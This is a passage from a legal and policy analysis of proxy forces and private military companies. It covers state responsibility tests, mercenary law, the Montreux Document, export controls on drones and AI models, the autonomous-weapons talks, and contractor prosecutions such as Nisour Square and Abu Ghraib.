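Russia built its sabotage networks within a few years, but it used messaging apps and relied partly on Wagner recruiters who had long worked with the GRU. Those networks consist largely of people willing to do a few jobs for money. AI could help a patron find many more of them, but a militia that can hold territory for years needs weapons, training and some reason to trust its patron. There is little evidence so far that AI can provide these any faster.

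## When international law holds a state responsible

A state can arm a proxy and pay most of its costs without the proxy's acts legally counting as the state's own. The state may therefore not be legally responsible for the people the proxy kills.

The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If a state's soldiers kill civilians in an attack that the laws of war permit, the act is attributable to the state but breaches no obligation, so the state is not responsible.

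### The rules of attribution

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its army, police and ministries. Their official acts count as the state's even if the officials exceeded their authority or disobeyed orders. In one early case, after failing to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, two Mexican officers took him to a barracks and shot him. An international commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position to do it. A group without official status can also count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument.

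Article 5 covers companies and other bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Opinio Juris' *Who is Responsible?* (2025) gives detention and border control as examples of such authority for private military companies. The rule applies only while the company is exercising that authority. If a railway company has police powers, for instance, the state is responsible for the company's arrests but not for its ticket sales.

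Under Article 8, anyone's conduct counts as a state's if they were acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. This is the most important rule for proxies, and courts have disagreed about how much control it requires.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, but approval alone is not enough. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, which made it an act of the Iranian state. Opinio Juris' *Recalling an Outlier for Gauging Russian Responsibility in its Relationship* (2023) suggests that lawyers may overlook Article 11 because they think it requires an explicit statement.

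### Two tests of control

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Their numbers reportedly grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. It argued that the contras were mercenaries under American command and that the United States was therefore responsible for all their crimes. In 1986 the court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra group.

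The International Court of Justice declined to attribute the contras' killings and kidnappings to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place, and the contras could have committed them without such control. Even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in supplying the force, selecting its targets and planning its operations was not enough. But the court did attribute the mining of Nicaragua's ports to the United States, because the people who laid the mines were paid by a US agency and acted on its instructions.

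The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) faced a different question in the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes during the war in Bosnia. Some of the charges applied only in an international conflict, so the judges had to determine whether the Bosnian Serb forces had fought on behalf of Yugoslavia.

For an organised armed group, the ICTY (1999) held that "overall control" was sufficient, meaning that the state helps to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as financing and equipping it. The judges reasoned that members of such a group normally obey its commander, so a state that controls the group should answer for all its activities, including those that go against the state's instructions. For individuals and loose groups, they kept a stricter rule: the state must have given specific instructions or publicly approved the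 act afterwards. They gave sabotage as an example, so even the ICTY's approach would require proof of instructions or approval for a lone arsonist recruited on Telegram.

The ICJ returned to the issue in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995 (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). The government in Belgrade had supported those forces and paid some of their officers. But the ICJ (2007) found that the forces had kept some real, though limited, independence. It also found no proof that Belgrade had ordered the massacre or controlled the operation.

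The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it stretched the link between a state and the act "almost to breaking point". It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, whereas the ICTY had thought that logic required the same conditions for both questions.

The choice of test matters most when a patron plans a campaign with a militia but leaves each raid to the militia's commanders. The patron is responsible for every raid under the overall control test but may be responsible for none under the effective control test. The ICTY worried that states would use private fighters and then disown them, while the ICJ wanted states to be responsible only for their own conduct. In a case against a state, the ICJ would apply its effective control test, which gives patrons a reason to keep their orders vague.

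### Wagner and Africa Corps

President Putin admitted that the state had fully funded Wagner, but that does not by itself make Russia responsible for the group's crimes. Van der Lugt (*Revisiting Plausible Deniability*, 2025) notes that funding falls short of effective control, and that money from other governments weakens the argument that Wagner depended completely on Russia. Wagner's own profits also suggest some independence, according to Armed Groups and International Law (*From Wagner to Africa Corps*, 2025).

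Article 5 does not help much either. Maddocks (2021), in *Russia the Wagner Group and the Issue of Attribution*, accepts that fighting for Russia is a governmental function but points out that Russian law did not authorise private military companies. Oddly, a state can therefore avoid responsibility under Article 5 by using a company that its own law forbids. Article 5 might fit a host state better. Wagner controlled customs posts in the Central African Republic, and that country could be responsible for what happened there if its law had given Wagner that role. But according to van der Lugt, the agreements behind such deployments were opaque and did not mention Wagner.

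Under Article 8, Wagner's conduct could be attributable to Russia in one battle but not in another. The Lieber Institute's *Justice and Accountability in the Era of Modern Mercenarism* contrasts Severodonetsk, where Wagner assisted Russian troops in June 2022, with the later offensive at Bakhmut, where it fought under its own command. The comparison concerns commanders' criminal liability, but the same evidence would matter for attribution. The Lieber Institute argues for using an overall control test instead, which would probably attribute Wagner's conduct in both battles to Russia.

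Van der Lugt sees some movement in that direction. In 2022 a Dutch court found that Russia had overall control of the separatists in eastern Ukraine when Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down. But this was a criminal trial, as Tadić was, so the court did not decide whether Russia itself was responsible.

The argument is much stronger for Africa Corps, which comes under Russia's defence ministry and is therefore probably an organ of the Russian state under Article 4. Russia would then be responsible for abuses the force's members committed on duty, even against orders. In September 2025 the UK Government told the UN Human Rights Council that Russia "bears full responsibility" for the force's atrocities because the Russian state contracts its personnel directly. But Britain is not neutral, and a contract may not be enough on its own, since Belgrade's payments to Bosnian Serb officers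 did not make them Serbian organs.

Russia could still argue that it had lent the force to a host government such as Mali's. Under Article 6, the acts of a borrowed state organ count as the borrower's, but only if the organ acts exclusively under the borrower's direction. A force that takes orders from Moscow would not qualify.

### A militia with its patron's drones

Suppose a state gives autonomous drones to a militia in a neighbouring country. The state's engineers train the recognition model, send regular updates and can disable any drone remotely, but nobody in the government orders any particular strike. The militia launches a drone over a road, and the drone destroys a bus full of civilians because its software misclassifies the bus as an army truck.

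| Test | Is the strike the patron's act? | A fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | No | The drone crew belong to the patron's army |
| Complete dependence (Article 4) | Probably not | The militia makes no real decisions of its own |
| Governmental authority (Article 5) | No | The patron's law gives the militia a public task, and it launches the drone as part of that task |
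| Instructions (Article 8) | No | The patron tells the militia to attack any vehicle on that road |
| Effective control (Article 8) | Probably not | The patron's staff approve the launch and set the search area |
| Overall control (*Tadić*) | Uncertain | The patron's officers help plan the militia's campaign |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | No | The patron acknowledges the strike and adopts it as its own |

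Effective control is the hardest of these to judge. The militia chose the time and the road, but the patron's model selected the bus as the target. In Nicaragua, by contrast, the contras chose their own victims. The CIA had given them a manual that advised the "neutralization" of local judges and officials, but the ICJ did not attribute their killings to the United States. Training a model is closer to giving an order than writing a manual is, because a contra commander could ignore the manual, while a drone automatically follows its model.

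The patron state must have controlled the specific operation. An engineer who trained the model months earlier may have known nothing about the attack. A court would probably treat a general recognition model as equipment, like a missile's guidance system. The case for attribution would be much stronger if the patron knew the attack was planned and, the night before, sent an update that added buses to the list of targets.

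The power to disable the drones is also not effective control unless the patron uses it to direct operations. The closest parallel in the Nicaragua case was the power to cut off aid, which a US congressional committee had called the only element of control available. The ICJ distinguished this potential for control from control actually exercised, and noted that the contras kept fighting after their military aid ended.

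A remote switch is faster and more precise than cutting off aid, and how it works could affect whether the patron is responsible under international law. An activation code that the drones need once a year is much like a supply contract, but a patron that issues a new code for each mission after seeing the planned search area is in effect approving each operation.

If the patron did have effective control, it could not escape responsibility by showing that it had told the software to attack only trucks. Conduct under a state's effective control is attributable to that state even when someone ignores its instructions. A court would still have to decide whether the mistaken attack broke the laws of war.

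JURIST's *AI-Enabled Drones, State Responsibility, and the Rule of Law* warns that autonomous weapons can disperse or remove responsibility. This is a bigger problem for prosecuting individuals than for holding states responsible, because prosecution usually requires proof of knowledge or intent. If a patron state's own soldiers launched a drone, Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility would make the strike the state's act, whatever target the software selected.

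### Duties that apply without attribution

A patron is also responsible for its own conduct. The ICJ found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, even though it did not attribute their crimes to the United States. A state that supplied drones to rebels could likewise be responsible for unlawful intervention without proof of who controlled the strike on the bus. This argument would not apply if the militia were fighting for the country's government with its consent.

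Some rules require due diligence, meaning that a state must take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serbs and must have known of the serious risk, but did not show that it had done anything to stop the killing. Bosnia did not have to prove that such an attempt would have succeeded.

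Belgrade claimed it had been powerless, but that would be much harder to believe from a patron with a working off-switch. The switch might therefore create a duty to act even if it did not amount to effective control. A state worried about attribution might then remove a switch that could have saved civilians. But the ICJ limited its ruling to genocide, and the strike on the bus would not be genocide. The court declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent other grave violations.

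The Geneva Conventions apply more widely. Their first article requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as a duty to use influence over others, including armed groups that a state supports. On that reading, a patron would probably be in breach if it learned about the bus and sent the next update without trying to correct the model. Some governments, including the US government, dispute that the duty is so broad. The ICJ held in the Nicaragua case that, at a minimum, a state must not encourage violations.

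The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers the original delivery of weapons. A member state may not authorise a transfer if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. In other cases, it must assess the risks before allowing an export. The treaty covers combat aircraft, missiles and some parts, but does not mention software, so an update to drones already delivered may fall outside it. Neither Russia nor the United States is a party.

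Another possible route is the convention against financing terrorism. *Smoke and Mirrors*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argues that Ukraine could try to show that Russia failed to stop Yevgeny Prigozhin from financing Wagner. Ukraine would then not have to attribute Wagner's acts to Russia. But the ICJ has held that the convention does not cover a state's own financing, so Putin's admission may weaken this claim. In 2024 the court also ruled that "funds" under the convention do not include weapons, which would exclude the drones in the example.

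Supporters can reasonably argue that these duties fill much of the gap left by the effective control test. The duties depend on what the patron knew and could have done, so no one has to prove that it ordered a particular strike. A patron that receives data from its drones and updates their software would also find it harder to claim ignorance.

One objection to these rules is that states rarely face consequences for breaking them. Bosnia sued in 1993 and waited fourteen years for a judgment. It received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because the court could not establish that action by Serbia would have averted it. The United States refused to take part in the main phase of the Nicaragua case, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

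Many cases never reach a ruling on state responsibility, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates under the Genocide Convention, accusing it of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, the group for which Colombian mercenaries fought. The court removed the case from its list two months later because the Emirates had opted out of the court's jurisdiction when joining the convention.

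National courts can act sooner on arms exports. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The Supreme Court later ruled that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the export licence.

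## Rules for private military companies

The law of state responsibility determines what a patron must answer for. The fighters and companies themselves are subject to other rules, including treaties against mercenaries, voluntary standards, national licensing laws and export controls. Most of these rules were written when private forces consisted of armed men, so they cover drone pilots reasonably well but are poorly suited to software engineers.

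### The six conditions in Article 47

Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a mercenary as someone who meets all six conditions listed below. Suppose a company working for one side in a war between two states hires two people from a neutral country. One is a former soldier who flies armed drones over the front from an office in a third country and earns four times as much as a local drone pilot. The other is an engineer who maintains the target recognition software. The conditions are paraphrased from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook.

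| Condition | Drone operator | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recruited the person specially to fight in an armed conflict | Yes | Probably not, since the job is to write software |
| The person takes a direct part in the hostilities | Yes, even from another country | Usually not |
| The main motive is private gain, and a party to the conflict promises far more than it pays comparable soldiers | Probably, but motive is hard to prove | Unclear, since few soldiers do comparable work |
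| The person is neither a national of a party nor a resident of territory it controls | Yes | Yes |
| The person does not belong to a party's armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| No outside state sent the person on official duty as a member of its own forces | Yes | Yes |

A contractor who operates an AI weapon may well be a mercenary, but the engineer who builds it almost certainly is not. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats designing and producing weapons as too remote from the harm they cause, unless the work is an integral part of a specific operation. An engineer who retrains a weapon's model overnight for an attack the next morning might therefore count as participating directly, but could still argue that he was not recruited to fight, which the legal definition of a mercenary also requires.

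The operator's employer can avoid the mercenary label by changing a single fact. The ICRC notes that the label does not apply to a neutral country's citizen who joins one side's army. In 1997 the British company Sandline planned to have its men in Papua New Guinea sworn in as "Special Constables", which would have helped them avoid the definition in the same way. The definition also excludes citizens of countries that are parties to the war. Global Challenges' *The Privatisation of War* (2019) points out that it therefore could not apply to American or British contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan.

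A foreign pilot who moves to the war zone may become a resident and so no longer count as a mercenary. Remote work closes this small loophole, because a pilot who works from abroad does not become a resident.

Being classed as a mercenary also has limited consequences. A mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war, but an operator in a distant office is unlikely to be captured, and a civilian who joins the fighting generally lacks those rights anyway. Being a mercenary does not in itself violate the Geneva Conventions or their protocols, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law. Article 47's definition applies only in international conflicts, so it would not have covered Executive Outcomes (EO) in Sierra Leone and does not cover the drone campaign in Haiti.

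### The two mercenary conventions

The UN's 1989 convention against mercenaries goes further by making their activity a crime, in civil wars as well as international ones. It keeps most of the Article 47 definition and adds a second one for foreigners who join a violent plot against a government or a state's territory. It also makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries.

The list of offences does not include supplying mercenaries with weapons or software. An engineer who taught mercenaries to use a targeting program might count as training them, but one who only sold them the program probably would not. The offences also require that someone involved be a mercenary. If autonomous drones did the fighting and the company employed only mechanics and programmers, a prosecutor might find nobody whom it had recruited "in order to fight". The definition for coup plots is more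 useful here because it covers people recruited to take part in "a concerted act of violence", which could include a technician who launches the drones.

The UN Mercenary Convention had 32 parties in January 2010, twenty years after the General Assembly adopted it, and the number has grown slowly since. The United States, Russia, China and Britain are not parties.

About thirty African states have joined the Organisation of African Unity's 1977 convention on mercenaries. The convention covers people who equip mercenaries, so it could apply to a drone or software supplier. But its central offence requires an aim of opposing self-determination or the stability or territorial integrity of another state. A government that hires foreigners to fight its own rebels does not have that aim, so the offence would not have covered Executive Outcomes' contracts in Angola and Sierra Leone.

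Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries for sixteen years, tried to close such gaps in his last report, dated December 2003. He wanted to make mercenary activity an international crime in its own right and to include mercenaries employed by private military companies in the definition. But he still described mercenaries as people with military training who sell their services for criminal activity. That definition would also exclude a civilian engineer, and it might exclude a hobbyist who had learned to fly an attack drone in a day.

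### The Montreux Document

The Montreux Document covers companies according to the services they sell, which avoids the problem of deciding who is a mercenary. Nearly sixty states now support it. It distinguishes between the contracting state, which hires the company, the territorial state, where the company operates, and the home state, where the company is registered or has its main management. Haiti is both the contracting and the territorial state for Vectus Global's drone strikes. If the pilots sat in another country, that country would arguably be a territorial state too.

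The first part of the Montreux Document restates law that already binds governments, whether or not they support the document. A state keeps its own legal obligations when it hires a company, and it may not hand over tasks that the laws of war reserve for officials, such as running a prisoner-of-war camp. The second part lists more than seventy good practices that are not legally binding. For example, it says that a government should check a company's past conduct before hiring it, and that a state where such companies are based should consider a licensing system.

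The document does not mention autonomy, but its examples of military services include maintaining and operating weapons systems. That description fits a drone pilot and probably an engineer who keeps a weapon's software running. It is less clear whether a firm that sells only satellite images or a list of likely targets provides a military service.

Vincent Bernard, a former adviser to the association that oversees the industry's code of conduct, thinks the examples are too narrow. In *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies*, a 2025 essay for the blog Opinio Juris, he says they should include data protection and operations in cyberspace. Some technology firms now help to deploy and run the systems they sell, so they may be providing military services even though they do not think of themselves as private military companies.

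### The Code of Conduct and its association

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which appeared in November 2010, addresses the companies directly. Its seventy provisions cover matters such as the use of force, detention, incident reporting and complaints. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, though at that time signing involved little more than promising to follow the code.

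Governments, companies and civil society groups then set up an association in Geneva to check whether companies kept that promise. Its membership is much smaller. Members accept monitoring, and companies seeking certification need an independent audit against a recognised industry standard. In *AI Broke the Code*, another 2025 essay for Opinio Juris, Lubin reports that the number of participating states and companies has fallen significantly.

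People harmed by a member company can complain to the association. It can examine whether the company's own grievance procedure works, offer to mediate, and suspend or expel a company that does not cooperate. But Lubin notes that it cannot impose a binding settlement or compel anyone to hand over evidence. A family in Port-au-Prince could use the association's complaint process only if they found out which company flew the drone and that company was a member.

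Expulsion matters only if clients care about membership. The US State Department, for instance, has required membership of companies that guard American diplomats, so an expelled company could lose that work. Expulsion would be a much weaker threat to a company whose client wanted secrecy.

Lubin thinks the Code's rules on technology apply too late. Article 25 requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights or the laws of war. But by the time a targeting system is in use, its developers have made thousands of choices about what it recognises and what records it keeps. Lubin would therefore add duties that apply while a company designs and trains a system.

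The same article forbids goods and services "derived from" violations. Lubin suggests that this could justify making a company delete a model it had trained on unlawfully obtained data. For example, if the strikes in Haiti were unlawful, as Human Rights Watch says they appear to be, a member company arguably could not sell a recognition model trained on videos of them. But the association would need to learn where the training data came from, and the company could decline to tell it.

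Bernard puts more weight on purchasing, because most security companies buy technology instead of making it. He proposes that companies review the legality of any new weapon or security technology before using it, much as Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons. This duty would make sense for a company that buys guided drones. But a small company could hardly review a closed recognition model unless the supplier let it test the software on the kinds of vehicles and people the company would encounter. A company would also have to repeat the review after every update that changed how the model chose targets.

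### The UN draft and the mercenary experts' report

Governments have discussed a UN instrument on private military and security companies since 2010 but have not settled whether it would be binding. The latest working group produced a revised fourth draft in March 2025 and met again in April 2026, when the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told it the world needed an effective framework.

The 2025 draft covers far more technology than the Montreux Document. Bernard quotes a definition of services that includes "flight operations, manned or unmanned", satellite surveillance, the transfer of military technology, and support for armed forces in cyberspace. He thinks this definition could cover software companies such as Palantir.

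The list of covered services has grown, but fewer services are now forbidden. According to Lubin, the draft prohibits governments from contracting out core powers including combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions also ruled out intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge. Dropping police powers from the list could matter a great deal in Haiti. A government that hired a company to attack gangs with drones could argue that the strikes were police work, not combat, but it would then have to defend them under the much stricter rules on police use of force.

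A ban on contracting out combat also doesn't settle what counts as combat when software does part of it. A contractor that launches armed drones is clearly fighting, but one that supplies a recognition model, updates it every week and has no say over launches could claim to be providing technical support, which the draft would regulate but not forbid.

The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, identified "cybermercenaries" as a category in 2020 and published a study of them in 2021, according to the CyberPeace Institute. JURIST's *UN experts warn of growing use of 'proxy actors'* (2025) notes that the Working Group's 2025 report drew attention to private proxies that operate drones.

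The group's 2026 report to the Human Rights Council, A/HRC/63/31, is about how mercenaries and private military companies use technology. According to the call for submissions, which Small Wars Journal published, the report was to examine both the development and the deployment of technology, including AI systems, data analytics, surveillance and autonomous weapons. This scope is wider than that of any treaty on mercenaries. Including development brings in engineers and suppliers whom Article 47 leaves out. However, the group can only make recommendations, which governments would have to turn into law.

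### National laws in three countries

The United States regulates military help to foreigners mainly as an export. A company or citizen that trains a foreign force or helps it use weapons provides a "defense service" and needs a State Department licence, such as the one Vectus holds for Haiti.

These rules also apply to computer work. In September 2021 three former members of US intelligence agencies and the military agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve charges that included providing hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. An American who adapted targeting software for a foreign militia without a licence would risk similar charges, although Article 47 would not cover him. The system's weakness is that a licence is granted in advance and does not require an American official to monitor what happens afterwards.

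South Africa passed a tougher law in 1998, after EO had made the country's veterans famous. The Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act bans mercenary activity, defined as direct participation as a combatant in armed conflict for private gain. The definition doesn't depend on nationality or relative pay, so a South African drone operator would find the Act much harder to escape than Article 47. The Act also requires government approval for other help to a party in a conflict, including training, intelligence support and procuring equipment.

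That last item can apply to a financier or supplier who takes no part in the fighting. In January 2005 Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty under the act over a helicopter linked to a failed coup plot in Equatorial Guinea. He received a suspended sentence and a fine of 3 million rand. A drone dealer could face similar questions about what they knew of a buyer's plans.

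The act has not kept South African veterans out of foreign wars. In 2015 a company chaired by EO's founder, Eeben Barlow, trained a Nigerian strike force and supported it in combat against the jihadist group Boko Haram. Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but the government never brought it into force.

Since 2015, Switzerland has required companies based there to tell the foreign ministry before they provide security services abroad, and to join the Code of Conduct. The company must then wait while the ministry decides, normally within fourteen days, whether to examine the case more closely. The law bans direct participation in hostilities and services likely to contribute to serious human rights violations.

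The Swiss definition of a security service is broad enough that the ministry has applied it to a manufacturer's technical support. In 2019 the ministry ordered the aircraft maker Pilatus to stop providing such support to the armed forces of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had bought its training planes. Pilatus contested the order. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold drones and then supplied updates and engineers, and many suppliers of guidance software work this way.

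None of these laws limits how much a machine may decide. They regulate people, companies and exports, and reach AI only through those.

| Regime | Autonomous systems | Data | Software suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 UN convention | No rule | No rule | Reaches those who train or finance mercenaries, but not those who only equip them |
| Montreux Document | No specific rule, but covers the operation of weapons systems | No specific rule | Covers firms that maintain weapons systems |
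| Code of Conduct | No specific rule | Members must respect privacy | Members must take reasonable steps against misuse of their products |
| UN draft of March 2025 | Covers unmanned flights | Covers intelligence and satellite surveillance | Covers transfers of military technology |
| US export licensing | Covers military drones, autonomous or not | Covers technical data about weapons | Requires a licence to help foreign forces use weapons |
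| South African act | No rule; the ban is on people who fight | Requires approval for intelligence support | Requires approval for operational support and procurement |
| Swiss act | No rule | Requires a declaration for intelligence services | Requires a declaration for maintaining weapons systems |

### Controls on drones, chips and models

Governments can also try to keep the technology from a force through export controls, which list the goods they cover and set technical thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls, covers drones that can fly out of the pilot's sight for at least an hour, or for at least thirty minutes if they can also take off in strong gusts. Many FPV drones fall below both thresholds because their batteries last less than half an hour. A drone designed to deliver explosives falls under separate rules for munitions, but a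 buyer can import a racing drone and add the explosive later.

A lower licensing threshold would cover millions of toys and camera drones, and customs services would have less time for the few shipments that matter. It makes more sense to control parts with fewer civilian uses, such as detonators and military guidance software.

Published software is hard to control because anyone abroad can already obtain it, so US export rules generally do not apply to it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May.

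China's proposed controls make a similar exception. On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, so the rules would not affect a militia that had already downloaded a Chinese model. They could affect it later if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, though the draft promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

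Developers that run models on their own computers have more control than a customs officer because they can see and block each request. A private force that loses its account can try to open another under a different name, but it has to keep deceiving the developer for as long as it needs the service.

Developers of open-weight models have no technical means of enforcing their terms of use once someone has downloaded the model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence then prohibited military uses, to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not shut the model off. It could in principle have sued, but a lawsuit would have been of little use, and would be of even less use against a militia with no known address.

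Hardware makers can limit where their products work. The Chinese company DJI long programmed its drones not to take off near airports and other sensitive sites, although users found workarounds. In January 2025 it replaced most of these restrictions in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. SpaceX has more lasting control over its Starlink terminals because they don't work without its satellites. The company said in February 2023 that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the terminals to control drones.

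These cases suggest that a supplier keeps control when the customer needs a continuing service. An encrypted guidance program that requires a new licence every month is much easier to withdraw than a motor or a downloaded model. A government could make such licences a condition of export, although a legitimate buyer would worry about losing the use of its weapons during a war.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

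Rules on weapons could fill a gap that the rules on companies leave. In Geneva in November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

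*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

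The experts had spent three years on the subject. Their chair told the conference's United Nations preparatory meeting that they had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold calls it heavily watered down.

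GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' earlier working draft from December 2025, gives some idea of whether such rules would reach private users. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the type of target beforehand. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would therefore probably qualify, but a drone with only terminal guidance would not.

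Most of the draft's practical measures are for states, which should limit the area, duration and number of attacks, make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and keep it under a responsible chain of command. The draft does not mention companies, but it does refer to parties to armed conflicts and to individuals, who remain responsible for their decisions. A militia or a contractor would therefore not be entirely outside the rules.

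States would also have to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". This clause is the most likely to affect a private military company, because the company's home state would have to act against its violations. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a similar clause but explicitly includes criminal penalties. Including them in the new instrument would give it more force against private users than a general duty to take "appropriate steps", which a government could meet by publishing guidance instead of prosecuting violators.

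The convention is also limited to armed conflict. If the strikes in Haiti are police operations, as their critics argue, an autonomous drone used there could fall outside an instrument meant to control such weapons. Human rights law would still apply, but it sets no specific limits on autonomy.

### Voluntary or binding rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that important governments, including the United States and Britain, accept them. Both countries support the Montreux Document but never joined the 1989 convention. Voluntary rules are also easier to update. Bernard reports that the Code's association and the foundation ICT4Peace have produced a toolkit on the responsible use of technology by security companies, while governments are still arguing over the legal status of the UN draft. Despite his criticisms, Lubin values the Code as a rare case of states, companies and civil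 society working together.

However, the companies that do the most harm have the least reason to join a voluntary code. Wagner did not need certification to work for the Kremlin, and a government that keeps the membership of its task force secret is unlikely to insist on outside monitoring. Lubin also questions the Code's assumption that governments will outsource security and that the task is to manage it, and he asks whether companies should do some of this work at all. A voluntary code cannot settle that question, because a company that disagrees can leave.

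Binding law also has a poor record. The 1989 convention on mercenaries has few parties, and a competent lawyer can get around its definition of a mercenary. South Africa's ban is much better drafted, but it did not stop South African veterans from fighting abroad. A new treaty with the same weaknesses would add little, and a strict one might attract only states that have no private military companies.

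The Swiss system is a useful compromise because it makes membership in a voluntary code a legal duty and lets a ministry stop a contract. Other home states could do the same without waiting for a treaty, and could also require companies to disclose who supplies and updates their targeting software. A company might move elsewhere to avoid these rules, but that would be harder if the governments that buy its services and the suppliers whose software it needs also refused to deal with companies outside the system.

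## Prosecuting and suing contractors and their suppliers

Licensing and certification can stop a company from taking a contract, but punishing a killing or compensating the victim's family takes a criminal trial or a lawsuit. Courts have rarely held private forces to account, even when people did all the shooting. Two cases from the war in Iraq came closest. One ended in pardons, and the plaintiffs in the other lost their verdict on appeal and have asked the US Supreme Court to restore it.

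### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 Blackwater guards opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy junction in Baghdad. The Iraqi government counted 17 dead civilians, and the FBI concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified. The guards said insurgents had attacked them.

Iraqi courts could not try the guards, because an order from the former occupation authorities still gave foreign contractors immunity. American jurisdiction was also doubtful, because the relevant law covered contractors abroad only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission, and these guards protected diplomats. Prosecutors persuaded the courts that the guards had supported the military by freeing soldiers from guard duty.

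In 2009 a judge threw out the first indictment because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards made under threat of losing their jobs. An appeals court revived the case two years later. About thirty Iraqi witnesses travelled to Washington for the 2014 trial, and a guard who had pleaded guilty testified against his former colleagues. The jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other men of manslaughter. After appeals and two further trials, Slatten had a life sentence and the others had about 12 to 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. Neither Blackwater nor Erik Prince faced charges over the killings.

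### The Abu Ghraib verdict

CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison. In late 2003 these interrogators and American soldiers subjected detainees to sexual assault, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) recounts. Former detainees sued the company in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law.

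Only two of their twenty original claims, both for conspiracy, reached a jury. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a first trial in April 2024 ended without a unanimous verdict. That November, a second jury awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

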